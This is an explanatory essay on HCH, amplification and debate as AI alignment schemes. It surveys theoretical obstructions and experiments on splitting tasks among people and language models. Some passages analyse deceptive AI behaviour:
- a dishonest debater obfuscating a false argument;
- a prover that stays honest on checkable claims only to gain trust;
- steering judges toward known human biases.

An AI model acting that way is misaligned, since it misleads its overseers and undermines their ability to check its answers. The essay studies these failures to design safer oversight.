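If we start from ∅ and keep amplifying without distillation, each round adds a level to a tree of copies of H, as it does when training is perfect. Christiano says that under some simple assumptions the sequence converges to a limit, Ω, which is very similar to HCH. No computer could calculate Ω, but it has a short description in terms of H.

So amplification can't reach a policy that does something Ω can't do. Christiano concludes that if we can't design a way for copies of H to do a task together, we can't design an amplification procedure that reaches a policy able to do it either. A sceptic who found such a task would have an argument against both readings.

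The converse fails because every policy in the chain has to be efficient, while Ω does not. The tree of copies described above can factor any 600-digit number. But nobody knows an efficient method for doing this, so there may be no suitable efficient policy for amplification to reach.

Training may also get stuck before it reaches an efficient policy. Fast tests can show whether a 600-digit number is prime without finding its factors. If H doesn't know about them, he can still have his copies try every possible factor, and Ω will give the right answer. But a model trained on this decomposition would have to learn to tell whether the number has a factor in a given range, for wider and wider ranges, which is as hard as factoring. No practical model is known to be able to answer those questions, even though the original question was easy. Training can continue only if H thinks of a better decomposition.

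### A random function in one person's head

Christiano gives one example of an obstruction he can prove. Suppose his brain contains a random function f that assigns 0 or 1 to every finite sequence of bits. The only way to learn the value of f for a sequence is to read him the sequence at one bit per second, after which he says the value. Suppose also that the amplification procedure lasts one day, or 86,400 seconds.

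Let the lower part contain every efficient policy that needs to know f only for sequences of up to 86,400 bits. By assumption, a complete table of these values can replace such a policy's knowledge of f. During amplification, the policy works with Christiano, and the table can replace his knowledge of f too, because nobody has time to read him a longer sequence. The amplified policy therefore needs only the same table, so amplifying a lower policy always gives another lower policy.

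A policy that gave the correct value of f for sequences of 86,401 bits would be in the upper part. The table doesn't help with these sequences, because f is random and its values for short sequences give no information about its values for longer ones. Extra copies of Christiano don't help either. Two of them could each listen to half of a long sequence, but the values of f for the two halves give no information about its value for the whole. With a time limit of twenty days, the same problem would start at 1,728,001 bits.

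The problem here is that no good decomposition exists. The nearest real equivalent would be a judgment about material that H would need longer than his time limit to read, and that he couldn't summarise without losing what he would have responded to.

How much the obstruction matters depends on what f represents. Christiano said that if f is just random bits, any other random bits would do as well. If it represents something about a person's values, he thought an AI could manage without it by relying on a basic understanding of what people want. The worst case is that f contains knowledge about how to act effectively, such as how to make accurate predictions, because an AI without that knowledge might lose out to one that had it.

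### Whether policies out of reach can be good

Christiano suggested that when there is an obstruction, we ask whether we can "sensibly define 'good behavior'" for the policies in the upper part. He suspected this would direct attention to the philosophically hardest parts of the problem. A commenter thought the question was circular, because we can't divide the policies into lower and upper until we can say which are better. The commenter guessed that by the upper part Christiano meant policies better than any that repeated amplification reaches, which probably exist but nobody can describe.

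The circularity does no harm for the random function, because the right answer is the value of f whether or not anyone can find it. The factors of a number don't depend on what H thinks either. But if the question is what a society should do about inequality, we may have no standard other than what people would conclude after a great deal of thought. If HCH is our account of that conclusion, no policy can do better than HCH, and no good policy is out of reach.

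Someone who uses HCH as a definition therefore has to decide what kind of definition it is. If "good" means "what HCH would say", HCH can't be wrong, even if H is a fool or his copies miss an obvious point. If HCH is supposed to agree with some independent standard, it can be wrong, and we can ask whether H's copies would find the decompositions they need. Most defenders seem to want the second kind, since they argue that HCH would give good answers, which would be pointless if its answers were good by definition.

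### General relativity without calculus

Christiano's other test case is less exact but closer to the work people would want from HCH. Each copy of H has one day and has never learned calculus, and together they have to write a very good textbook on general relativity. The most natural approaches need at least one copy to understand the theory, but it may be impossible to teach it to anyone in a day. If so, the understanding would have to be spread across many copies, who would still have to write individual sentences that explain the theory correctly. Christiano said this "sounds like a hard problem".

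Some of the work splits easily. Checking a proposed solution of Einstein's equations requires calculating 40 intermediate quantities, all from the same formula. A copy could spend most of the day learning the rules for derivatives and then calculate one of those quantities. The explanation is harder to divide. Somebody has to decide, for instance, that the reader should understand why a falling person feels weightless before reading about curved space. The copy who writes about weightlessness needs to know how the idea is used in later chapters, in mathematics that the copy has never seen.

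The pointers in strong HCH might help here, because a copy could write about curvature by asking questions about it as needed, without ever learning the whole concept. It is unclear whether a person could write a good explanation this way. When Christiano proposed experiments with people, he thought the most interesting obstacle to study was a concept slightly too complicated for any single participant to understand. He said the usual approaches to collaboration mostly don't address this obstacle.

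Christiano guessed that a ten-level tree might get as far as general relativity, assuming the copies could use pointers. He added that it depended on the person and that most people were less optimistic. The commenter cousin_it replied that a day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus, and asked Christiano to describe a typical day at different levels of the tree. Nobody answered in that discussion. A description would have helped, because textbooks on relativity show that someone can explain the theory in short steps, but not that people who have never seen it would find those steps. Yudkowsky's example of Hessian-free optimization raises the same difficulty.

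Christiano gave a reason to think that finding might not be much harder than checking. He suggested studying how people could quickly evaluate experts' arguments. This looks easier than solving problems from scratch, but he thought the difference was probably superficial, because a group that can reliably evaluate arguments can create them far more easily, for example by proposing many and keeping those that pass.

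### Ramanujan's theorems

Alex Zhu challenged the same idea in *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* (2019). The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan compiled nearly 3,900 results and had a reputation for sudden insights that he couldn't explain. Zhu accepts that people can verify such results by explicit reasoning, since later mathematicians have proved nearly all of them. But he sees no reason to think such reasoning could replace the intuitions that produced them.

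Zhu's title refers to a condition that Christiano proposed for HCH. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano asks whether large teams of people can carry out any reasoning that works, or whether some of it is beyond human understanding. He defines a property called ascription universality. Roughly, a question-answering system has this property if it "epistemically dominates", or is better informed than, any simpler computation. Zhu argues that if HCH has the property, it should be able to dominate an AI theorem-prover that reasons as Ramanujan did.

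In the best-known story about Ramanujan's insight, he was given a puzzle about a street with houses numbered 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The task was to find n and the house x for which the numbers to its left add up to the same total as those to its right. Ramanujan answered with a continued fraction that solved the whole class of such puzzles, and said he knew what form the answer would take as soon as he heard the problem.

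A commenter on Zhu's post pointed out that the problem reduces to a famous type of equation. The condition on the two sums is x² = n(n + 1)/2, which can also take the form

(2n + 1)² − 2(2x)² = 1.

This is a Pell equation, which mathematicians routinely solve with continued fractions. The relevant fractions here approximate the square root of 2: 3/2, 17/12, 99/70, 577/408 and so on. In each, the numerator is 2n + 1 and the denominator is 2x. The fraction 577/408 gives n = 288 and x = 204, the only solution in the required range.

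The commenter thought that an experienced mathematician could see the connection to Pell's equation within a minute and would then think of continued fractions almost at once. Bruce Berndt, who proved all 3,542 theorems in the notebooks Ramanujan kept before he went to Cambridge, is convinced that Ramanujan worked out every step. Ramanujan famously remarked from a hospital bed that 1729 is the smallest number that is a sum of two cubes in two different ways, but Berndt says Ramanujan had recorded this in a notebook years before. The commenter concluded that anyone able to imitate today's leading mathematicians should be able to imitate Ramanujan.

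That removes much of the mystery about Ramanujan but doesn't fully answer Zhu. After spending hundreds or thousands of hours on similar problems, an expert sees the connection in a minute, but H has only an hour or a day. No single copy of H has that much experience, so the copies, like the people who had to write about relativity, would need some substitute for it.

Unlimited labour can partly substitute for insight. If a theorem has a proof of 1,000 symbols from an alphabet of 100, there are 10^2,000 possible texts of that length, and a tree with ten branches at each point can search them all in about 2,000 levels. HCH as a definition could therefore find the proof without any insight. But this doesn't help H to think of the theorem, or to recognise which true statements are interesting.

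Christiano also wanted HCH to do this without much extra computation. He assumed that if HCH with a budget of N could simulate a computation, HCH with a budget of k × N could epistemically dominate it, for some modest k. Another commenter thought HCH would have to work out how the theorem-prover operated and then reproduce its reasoning, which could take far more than k times the work. Suppose N is a million steps. If k is 10, domination takes ten million steps, but if it requires N² steps, it takes a trillion. Somebody else suggested a weaker requirement for one of Christiano's applications, treating any computation that HCH couldn't understand within the budget as unsafe. This would avoid trusting something nobody understood, but might also exclude the most capable systems.

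HCH might not have to understand an intuition to use it. One participant in a later discussion said that a universal reasoner may rely on an intuition "because it works". If people have proved all 3,000 of a theorem-prover's claims, that is good evidence for its next one. But this record fits the hypothesis that the prover's claims are all true and the hypothesis that they are reliably true only when people can check them equally well. A prover with aims of its own might be honest about checkable claims to gain trust. If the two hypotheses were equally likely at the start, they are still equally likely after 3,000 successes, and H has to look inside the prover to tell them apart.

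### What complexity theory proves

The prime numbers and proofs above have exact standards of correctness, and theorists can go further by replacing H with a program. They usually assume the program runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. The problems such a program can solve on its own form the class P. If it only has to check solutions it is given, it can handle the class NP, which is probably much larger.

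Debate can take the same program further still. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proved that with perfect debaters and enough rounds, the program can judge any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. They illustrate this by counting primes. Suppose Alice claims there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. She has to say how many are in each half, and gives 15 up to 50 and 11 above. The correct number for the upper half is 10, so Bob challenges that count, and Alice has to divide the upper half again. Each time she divides a range, at least one of her counts must be too high. After about seven rounds, she is left claiming that a single number, perhaps 91, is prime, and the judge can see that 91 = 7 × 13. A debate about the primes below 2^1,000 would take only about 1,000 rounds,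 though no computer could count them.

Hubinger applied the method to HCH in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020). He assumes that H is a polynomial-time program that can consult the model, and that the model is optimal, so it gives exactly HCH's answers. H can then use the tree to run any program whose memory is small enough for a copy to read. Each copy reads the program's memory, carries out one step and passes the result to the next copy. This solves any problem in PSPACE.

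Hubinger soon found a better strategy, which he published in *Weak HCH accesses EXP*. "Weak HCH" is HCH without pointers. Each copy asks about one small part of the memory, such as the symbol in a particular place after a particular step, instead of passing on the whole memory. The answer depends only on a few symbols one step earlier, which further copies can supply. A copy can ask about step 2^1,000 because that number has only 302 digits. Weak HCH can therefore solve any problem in EXP, the class of problems that take at most exponential time. Strong HCH, which has pointers, can solve any problem that a computer program can solve.

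These results don't contradict Harth, even though HCH does better in them than debate, because the proofs take for granted what he doubted, that H would find the right decomposition. Hubinger only requires that for every problem H has some strategy that works, and in his proofs the strategy is to run a program that already solves the problem. If H knew a program that could write a good textbook on relativity, he could have his copies run it, and none of them would need to know what it was for. But he doesn't know such a program, and running one he didn't understand would lead back to Yudkowsky's Chinese Room Bureaucracy.

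People's abilities also differ from those of polynomial-time programs. One commenter on Hubinger's results noted that complexity classes describe how difficulty grows with problem size, whereas people have fixed resources. The commenter could solve small cases of a problem that is hard in general, but couldn't multiply a trillion numbers, which is easy for a computer. Another pointed out that a problem can have a fast algorithm that nobody knows. For example, a program that prints a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs very quickly, but someone had to find the proof before anyone could write the program.

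Optimal models are a further idealisation. A third commenter argued that physical machines can't solve problems as hard as these, so no real model would behave like the optimal one. An argument that the optimal model is safe therefore doesn't show that a real one is. Another participant agreed, but thought this only meant that researchers need guarantees that also hold for imperfect models. Hubinger described his proofs as something like analogies for comparing how powerful different schemes are in theory. Irving and colleagues had likewise called their results "analogies only", and said that whether debate works with people is an empirical question.

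### Flaws that nobody can locate

Debate was supposed to make good decompositions easier to find, because a debater who knows one can show it to the judge. This depends on a claim central to Irving and colleagues' proposal, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano described how this can fail, which they called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater splits an easy question into parts so hard that nobody can say which is wrong.

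Suppose Alice claims that a certain 600-digit number is prime. Bob runs a fast primality test and learns that it isn't. Alice then breaks her claim into ten smaller ones by dividing the possible factors into ten ranges and claiming that each range contains no factor. Together these claims imply that the number is prime, so Bob knows that at least one is false, but he can't tell which without finding a factor.

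In the original form of recursive debate, Bob has to choose one of Alice's ten statements to challenge. If only one is false and he has to guess, he has a one-in-ten chance of choosing it. Alice then splits the range covered by the statement he chose into ten again. After 300 rounds, the chance that Bob has chosen the false statement every time and reached the factor is 1 in 10^300. If he misses it once, the rest of the debate is about a true statement and Alice wins, even though she doesn't know where the factor is either.

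Here Bob could show the judge his test, but on other questions he might have no proof that the judge could follow. The judge also can't distrust every argument in which Bob fails to find a flaw. If the number had been prime, an honest Alice could have offered the same ten statements, and Bob wouldn't have found a flaw in those either. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) notes that the problem arose naturally in earlier experiments.

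If HCH is read as a definition, the problem largely disappears for questions like this one, because an unlimited tree can check all ten ranges and every number in them. The problem is much more serious for a training procedure, where the debaters have limited computing power and the judge sees only one path through the tree. Harth's idealised version has perfect debaters who could always find the flaw. Real debaters may not find it, so his condition that a good tree exists is not enough for them.

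### Giving the burden back to the prover

An earlier proposal from 2024 avoided obfuscation by giving up recursion and requiring the debaters to write out the complete argument in a form a person could judge. For a large piece of software, they would have to explain how and why every part of the code works, even the parts nobody doubted. Brown-Cohen and colleagues wanted to keep the advantage of recursive debate, which is that the judge only has to look at one small point.

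They do this by changing what the two sides have to find. Alice, the prover, still splits the problem into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, now gives a probability for each claim instead of having to say which one is false. Alice then chooses one claim to debate further and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. If neither can find a flaw, Bob wins.

Suppose that, as far as Alice and Bob can tell, the factor of the 600-digit number is equally likely to be in any of the ten ranges. Bob can say that each range has a 90 per cent chance of containing no factor. The ten 10 per cent chances of a factor add up to one, as they should if exactly one range contains it. Alice would have to show that one of his figures is wrong, but the flaw her trick relies on is hidden from her too, so she can't reliably do this without knowing more about where the factor is.

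Bob doesn't need to be much more powerful than Alice. In the proof, Alice chooses a strategy first, and Bob then finds his by repeatedly playing Alice against herself. If Alice's method could detect a mistake in Bob's probabilities, Bob can use the same method to find and correct it. He continues until Alice can't tell his probabilities from the truth, though they may still be wrong in ways that neither of them can detect.

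Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice can always win if she has a suitable decomposition into problems she can solve. They also prove that an honest Bob with computing power comparable to Alice's can win on average against a dishonest Alice, even if she obfuscates.

A suitable decomposition has to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't greatly change the probability of the main one. Suppose an argument has 100 independent steps and fails if any of them is wrong. If each step is 99 per cent likely to be right, the whole argument is about 37 per cent likely to be right. At 98 per cent per step, the figure falls to about 13 per cent:

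0.99^100 ≈ 0.37, but 0.98^100 ≈ 0.13.

Bob can defeat such an argument by lowering each of his estimates a little. The same change would hardly affect an argument that needs only 60 of 100 independent pieces of evidence to be sound. For software, Alice would need enough tests to make it likely that the code works, even though Bob doubts each test.

The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper was wrong because the definition of stability used conditional probabilities, which describe how likely one claim is given others. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who later joined as authors, found and corrected the error. The definition in the revised version, from July 2026, instead limits the effect of changes in the probability of each claim taken separately.

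Stability is necessary only for the method to be useful. If Alice has a correct but unstable argument, she loses, because the protocol can't distinguish it from a false argument of the same form. She needs only one stable decomposition, and training should reward her for finding it, but some problems may not have one that she can find efficiently. An example might be a long mathematical proof in which every line is essential and people can't check the lines with certainty. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think it is reasonable to be suspicious of arguments that depend so precisely on many uncertain human judgments.

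The main results also apply only to questions whose correct answer, whether "yes" or "no", has a proof that someone could check with the help of human judgment. Under the protocol, Bob doesn't have to find the flaw in a bad argument, but a good argument still has to exist, and Alice still has to find a stable way to split it up.

Finally, the guarantees assume that human judgment is correct once the debate reaches a simple enough question. If people always make the same mistake about a certain kind of question, Alice could steer the debate towards questions of that kind. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists this among its open problems and asks whether a version of the protocol could let the estimator block questions that exploit such a bias.

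## What experiments show about splitting problems up

Researchers have tested how well real people, and more recently language models, can solve problems in pieces. What the results mean for HCH depends partly on who chose the split, because workers who carry out somebody else's plan haven't shown that they could make one. It also depends on whether anyone already knew that the task could be split, as Christiano and colleagues did when they chose their puzzles in 2018.

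### People working in short turns

The best-known test with people is Ought's relay programming. A player gets ten minutes on a hard programming problem, writes notes for the next player and leaves. The next player gets ten minutes with the problem and the notes, and so on. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles.

One candidate problem was to find the smallest cube whose digits can be rearranged to form exactly five cubes, including itself. For example, rearranging the digits of 345³ = 41,063,625 gives two more cubes, 384³ = 56,623,104 and 405³ = 66,430,125. The person who suggested the problem didn't expect to get far in ten minutes, but was 75 per cent confident of solving it in five hours.

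Rohin Shah wrote down a prediction before anyone had played. He thought ten-minute turns would make the cubes problem nearly impossible, because it is hard to explain an idea even to a copy of yourself. He guessed that the relay would slow the work at least fiftyfold:

50 × 5 hours = 250 hours = 1,500 turns of ten minutes.

He suspected the players would never solve it unless one of them could do the whole problem in a single turn, but said he was probably failing to imagine clever strategies they might develop, though he expected those to take a long time. For a 45-minute problem, he thought the fifth player might well ignore the notes, work out the answer and leave an algorithm for the others to write up.

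A participant later told Wentworth something similar: the notes were mostly useless, and players spent their turns catching up or repeating each other's work. Eventually one player, usually the same one, would ignore the notes and solve the whole problem in one turn.

The cubes problem shows how this can happen. Two numbers are rearrangements of each other if their digits match once sorted, and all three cubes above become 01234566. So a short program can sort the digits of every cube and look for groups of five that match. The first such group contains 5,027³ = 127,035,954,683. A player who thinks of sorting the digits can finish in minutes, but a player who doesn't has little to pass on. Other problems were easier to divide, such as a puzzle one player remembered that needed a fast test for whether a number is prime. Somebody could write that test in ten minutes without understanding the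 rest of the puzzle.

The relay differed from HCH in that it was a chain of people rather than a tree, every player inherited the whole problem, and the players were different people with little practice. Using different people makes the result look worse for HCH, because a gifted player sometimes rescued the relay. In HCH every player is H, so if H can't solve the problem in one turn, the next copy can't either unless the notes help.

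Wentworth thought the result confirmed what companies show every day. Shah, who had predicted it, thought Ought had deliberately chosen very hard cases, and said he would have been much more optimistic about turns of thirty minutes. Neither Wentworth, a sceptic, nor Shah, who was more hopeful, found the result surprising, so it does little to decide between them. It does count against a training procedure that relies on unpractised people with ten minutes each.

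In 2020, Ought tested whether people could judge an argument in pieces, which is closer to Cotra's narrower condition that H only has to evaluate a model's proposal. Ought wrote short arguments for claims about film reviews and showed each participant a single step, without the review or the other steps. This exposed some of the bad arguments, because one of their steps looked implausible. But participants often disagreed about whether a step was sound, even though the arguments had only a few steps. For example, an argument that a critic liked a film might quote "I have rarely laughed so much". That step would look fine to a participant who couldn't see that the review continues "and never for such bad reasons".

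Of the experiments, OpenAI's 2021 work on summarising books came closest to the procedure reading, because it used decomposition to train a model. A fixed algorithm cut each book into passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised the summaries, until only one summary was left. People who gave feedback compared each summary only with the text it came from, so nobody had to read a whole book to train the model. People who had read the books rated about one in twenty of the final summaries as being as good as a summary written by a person.

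This showed that people can supervise a task piece by piece when the whole would take them too long to check. But the designers chose a task that divides fairly naturally, and they decided how to split it. Their algorithm also loses some of what makes a summary good. If a character in chapter 2 hides a letter that explains the ending, the model has to include or omit the letter before the text shows that it matters.

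### A million moves without an error

Language models are much cheaper than people, so researchers can now divide tasks far more finely. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another with the help of a third. The player may move only one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes

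2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

In earlier experiments, leading models usually succeeded with five or six disks and almost always failed with more.

Meyerson and colleagues asked for one move per call. Each call received the rules, a general strategy, the current position and the previous move. It returned the next move and the new position, which went to the next call. Several calls answered each question, and the system accepted an answer once it was k votes ahead of every other. If each call is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers agree, which is the worst case, then

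chance that a step is right = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

If p is 0.999, the chance of a perfect solution without voting is about 1 in 10^456. With k = 3, a step fails about once in a billion times, and the chance of a perfect solution rises to about 99.9 per cent. GPT-4.1-mini, a small and cheap model, used k = 3 and solved the puzzle without a mistake.

Voting works only if the calls, like the copies of H, don't share too many mistakes. In this experiment, confused answers tended to be very long or in the wrong format, so the software discarded them. This reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong, though one step still needed 18 rounds of voting. If a question misled every copy of H in the same way, there would be no such warning sign, because a mistaken moral judgment can be short and neatly written.

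The result is good evidence that unreliable workers can carry out a very long plan accurately, which the procedure reading requires. It isn't evidence that they could have made the plan, because the researchers defined the steps and put the strategy in every prompt. Meyerson and colleagues also distinguish execution from insight. They leave open whether there are important problems that can't be divided this way, or whose division would take too much computation to find. They also tried having models propose ways to split a task and vote on the proposals. This gave promising results on multiplying large numbers, but people already know how to split that task too.

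They suggest that tiny steps could make AI safer, since a call that is given only one step has little opportunity to collude with others. But such a call also can't recognise a harmful plan and refuse to help, as in Yudkowsky's Chinese Room Bureaucracy.

### Models that choose their own splits

In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) let the model decide how to split up the problem. Their system stores a long text in a programming environment instead of giving it all to the model at once. The model writes code that searches the text, cuts it up and calls a model on the pieces. With further levels of recursion, the called models can split their own pieces too.

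One test required the model to compare nearly every pair of entries in a list of about 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). GPT-5 alone scored 0.1 per cent. It scored 58 per cent with one level of calls to a smaller model, and 76 per cent with three levels. The list fitted easily into GPT-5's context, so the improvement didn't come from getting around a limit on input length.

On another test, the system answered questions from a thousand documents containing 6 to 11 million tokens, far more than GPT-5 can read at once. It scored 91 per cent with one level of calls and 88 per cent with none. Almost all the benefit came from keeping the documents outside the model and searching them with code, so a system that can split tasks may score well for reasons other than splitting.

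Adding levels sometimes made results worse in these experiments, although in HCH more levels mean more help. Another model, Qwen3-Coder, scored 48 per cent on a long-text test with one level, 26 per cent with two and 32 per cent with three. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to programming errors, which the model made at every level. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), a reproduction with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, also describes redundant calls and sharply rising costs, apparently caused by deeper recursion.

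Their most informative test for HCH used problems made of several subproblems that depend on one another, so that a good way to split each problem certainly existed. They compared GPT-5.2 working alone, GPT-5.2 choosing its own splits, and GPT-5.2 with hints about how to split the problems:

| Subject | Alone | Own splits | Splits with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26.0% | 5.6% | 32.0% |
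| Computer science | 40.4% | 11.0% | 46.0% |
| Chemistry | 37.0% | 50.0% | 52.0% |
| Logic | 53.6% | 86.7% | 99.0% |
| Chess | 36.6% | 93.0% | 99.0% |
| Overall | 38.7% | 50.6% | 65.6% |

In mathematics and computer science, the model did much worse when it had to split the problems itself than when it worked alone, but better than alone when it had the hints. This illustrates Harth's distinction, since a good decomposition existed and the model could use it, but mostly didn't find it without the hints. The hints are like the manual that Alice's team writes for Bob, so the result supports Saunders's view that much of the work has to happen beforehand.

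The comparison has two weaknesses. The recursive system could run code, which may explain much of its success in chess and logic. The researchers also don't report how well the model did with the same hints when it tackled each problem whole, and the hints might have helped it there too.

A model can partly learn how to split problems up. The researchers trained a small model on 1,000 records of a larger one dividing up tasks, and its scores on four unrelated tests rose by a median of 28 per cent. This training differed from distillation in iterated amplification because the small model copied the splitting as well as the answers, and its teacher was a larger model rather than the small model with help.

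In a further experiment, a model trained on texts of 64,000 tokens could also handle texts of a million tokens. People who read HCH as a definition similarly hope that a model trained on shallow trees will give the answers that deep trees would give. But in this experiment a program could check every answer, and the model still had to split the problem each time it answered.

### Many agents against one at equal cost

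Several copies of a model may do better than one simply because they do more work. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) illustrates this with results from an earlier study of debate, averaged over 14 combinations of model and test. A single model answered 67.0 per cent of questions correctly. When five copies answered separately, taking their most common answer gave 74.7 per cent. After the copies debated, the figure was 71.5 per cent.

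The same paper reviews nine studies. In 123 comparisons, a group of agents did better than a single answer from one model. In 53 of these, the group lost its advantage when the single model could also answer several times. Much of this evidence comes from debates in which every agent sees the whole question, so it has little bearing on dividing a question into parts.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, tested splitting problems up. They used questions that need several facts in sequence, such as how many people live in the town where the mother of a film's director was born. In one of their two question sets, each question combines four simpler ones, so those questions were known to be divisible. In one arrangement, a planner divided the question into steps, and workers took them in order and passed on their results. In another,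 workers took separate subtasks at the same time. Each team was compared with a single model that had the same total budget of thinking tokens.

With 1,000 tokens, the single model was right 41.8 per cent of the time, averaged over both sets and four models. The step-by-step team scored 37.9 per cent and the parallel team 36.9 per cent. With 10,000 tokens, the single model scored 42.6 per cent, the step-by-step team 38.7 per cent and the parallel team 39.9 per cent. The teams did better than the single model only with 100 tokens, which was too few for useful reasoning.

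Tran and Kiela explain why a single model might have the advantage. Let C be everything it can read, M the messages that team members write from C, and Y the correct answer. If I(Y; C) is the amount of information that C contains about Y, then

I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C).

Messages can't contain more information about the answer than C, the material they came from, so a single model that made perfect use of C would do at least as well as a team working from the messages. The copy at the top of HCH would likewise do at least as well if he could take in everything the copies below him read and thought. He needs their answers because he can't take in that much.

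Real models don't make perfect use of what they read. The step-by-step team did better than the single model when Tran and Kiela replaced 70 per cent of the context with random tokens, but generally not when they deleted text or added irrelevant sentences.

The single model may also have split the questions in its own reasoning, but it kept all its intermediate results together. So the experiment counts more against dividing the work among separate workers, the subject of the factored cognition hypothesis, than against working in steps.

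On 1,175 questions from one set, Gemini 2.5 Flash working alone was right 389 times and the team 337 times, but 72 of the team's correct answers were to questions the single model got wrong. Anyone who could always tell which of the two to trust would have been right 461 times, or 39 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for the single model. So H could still get an improvement worth training on from a weaker team, if he could recognise its good answers.

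The value of splitting also depends on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 combinations of model, task and team structure with matched computing budgets. A team with a coordinator did 80.8 per cent better than a single agent on financial analysis, but every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse on planning in a game. These are relative changes, so an 80.8 per cent gain would turn a score of 30 into about 54. In financial analysis, one agent can look up a company's revenue while another looks up its costs. In the planning game, each move changes what the next one can be, and the agents used up their budgets keeping one another informed.

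Adding agents also tended to make results worse once a single agent succeeded more than 45 per cent of the time. Mistakes multiplied about 17-fold when agents worked independently, but only about fourfold when a coordinator checked their work. The researchers chose the team structures and used them to build a statistical model, which picked the best structure for 87 per cent of held-out cases. So a developer can partly predict where splitting will help. The results fit Wentworth's view that some tasks split well and others badly. But six tests can't show whether most of the problems that matter for alignment are more like the financial analysis or the planning game.

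Amplification doesn't require a team to do better with equal resources. A team that uses ten times the resources and does slightly better would be a poor product, but it could be useful for training the next model.

These results are a bigger problem for HCH as a procedure if a single model that reasons for ten times as long does better than the team. A developer could then train the next model to give those answers directly. That would still be amplification, but without decomposition, and H's choices would no longer define what counts as a good answer. If HCH is a definition, comparisons at equal compute hardly matter, because the imagined copies use no compute.

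### Workers who last longer

Models can also now complete much longer tasks without anyone splitting the tasks up. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A correction in March 2026 lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent, which is small compared with the growth.

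By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gave estimated time horizons of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Horizons have therefore passed a full working day, but how far is unclear, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

This weakens the objections that depend on workers lasting only a day. Unlike the people Yudkowsky imagined, a current model can already do calculus when it starts, and its training data probably covered Hessian-free optimization too. The relay players spent most of their turns catching up, which a worker who stays with a problem doesn't have to do. Such a worker may also notice connections between parts of a project, which Byrnes expects a larger, more divided team to miss.

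But these workers are models, whereas the tree in HCH consists of copies of H. A tree of capable models might easily invent the Hessian-free method, but its answers would be the models' and not H's unless someone could show that the models judge as H would. If HCH is read as a definition, the objection about one-day lives still applies to any H who has only a day. If it is read as a procedure, a model can do most of the work, but the person supervising it still has limited time to understand what it did.

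Longer horizons also make decomposition less necessary for capability. A 12-hour task is about 206 times as long as GPT-4's horizon, so somebody using GPT-4 would have had to divide it into hundreds of pieces. Claude Opus 4.6 can attempt the whole task and succeed about half the time. So far, training models to work for longer has been a more direct way to get a model that can do a day's work than finding ways to split the work.

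Splitting can still make the work more reliable. Suppose a model is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task. With a horizon of 12 hours, it would complete a piece with 99 per cent reliability only if the piece took a person about ten minutes:

720 minutes × log₂(1/0.99) ≈ 10.4 minutes.

With GPT-4's horizon, each piece could take only about three seconds. So longer horizons allow larger pieces, which lose less information, and a developer can use votes or other checks between pieces. A person can also inspect the result of a ten-minute piece more easily than that of a whole day's work.

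Time horizons are weaker evidence about the tasks that HCH was meant for. METR's tasks are mostly in software and related technical work, where a program can usually score the result. Even if a model can work on its own for a day, its developers still need a way to score its advice on economic policy.

### Tasks with known answers

Most of these experiments needed a way to mark the answers, and that limits what either failure or success can show.

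A failure shows that particular workers didn't find a decomposition in the time they had, not that none exists. If Zhang and colleagues had stopped before they tried the hints, they might have concluded that splitting was useless for the mathematics problems, because the score had fallen from 26 to 5.6 per cent. That failure would still have been bad news for anyone planning to train a model with workers like those, but it would matter less for HCH as a definition, because its copies can search for much longer. Showing that no decomposition exists requires a proof, like Christiano's for the random function. Even a question that splits easily can look hopeless if a dishonest debater chooses the split, as with obfuscated arguments.

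Success in these experiments shows that people or models can divide a task whose answer somebody already knows or can check, but not that judgments of good behaviour divide in the same way. The position of a disk is right or wrong whatever anyone thinks of it, and a mistake in one step shows up in the final position. If a tree of workers judges whether a housing policy is fair, one might assess its cost, another its effect on tenants and a third its effect on landlords. Each report could be accurate, but the verdict could still leave out something that a person who had considered the whole policy would have cared about, and there would be no answer sheet to reveal the omission.

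Researchers could test part of this by asking one person to spend a week on a moral question, then giving the same question to a tree of people who have an hour each. The people in the tree would need to think much like the first person, because they stand in for copies of H. If the verdicts usually matched, that would be evidence that splitting preserves judgments one person can make in a week. Researchers couldn't make this comparison for questions that would take a person a lifetime, because they would have only the tree's verdict.

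## What each kind of failure would mean for each reading

A tree of workers might need an impractical amount of resources to find good answers, fail to find them however long it works, or produce clever but harmful answers. These failures have different consequences for HCH as a definition and HCH as a procedure.

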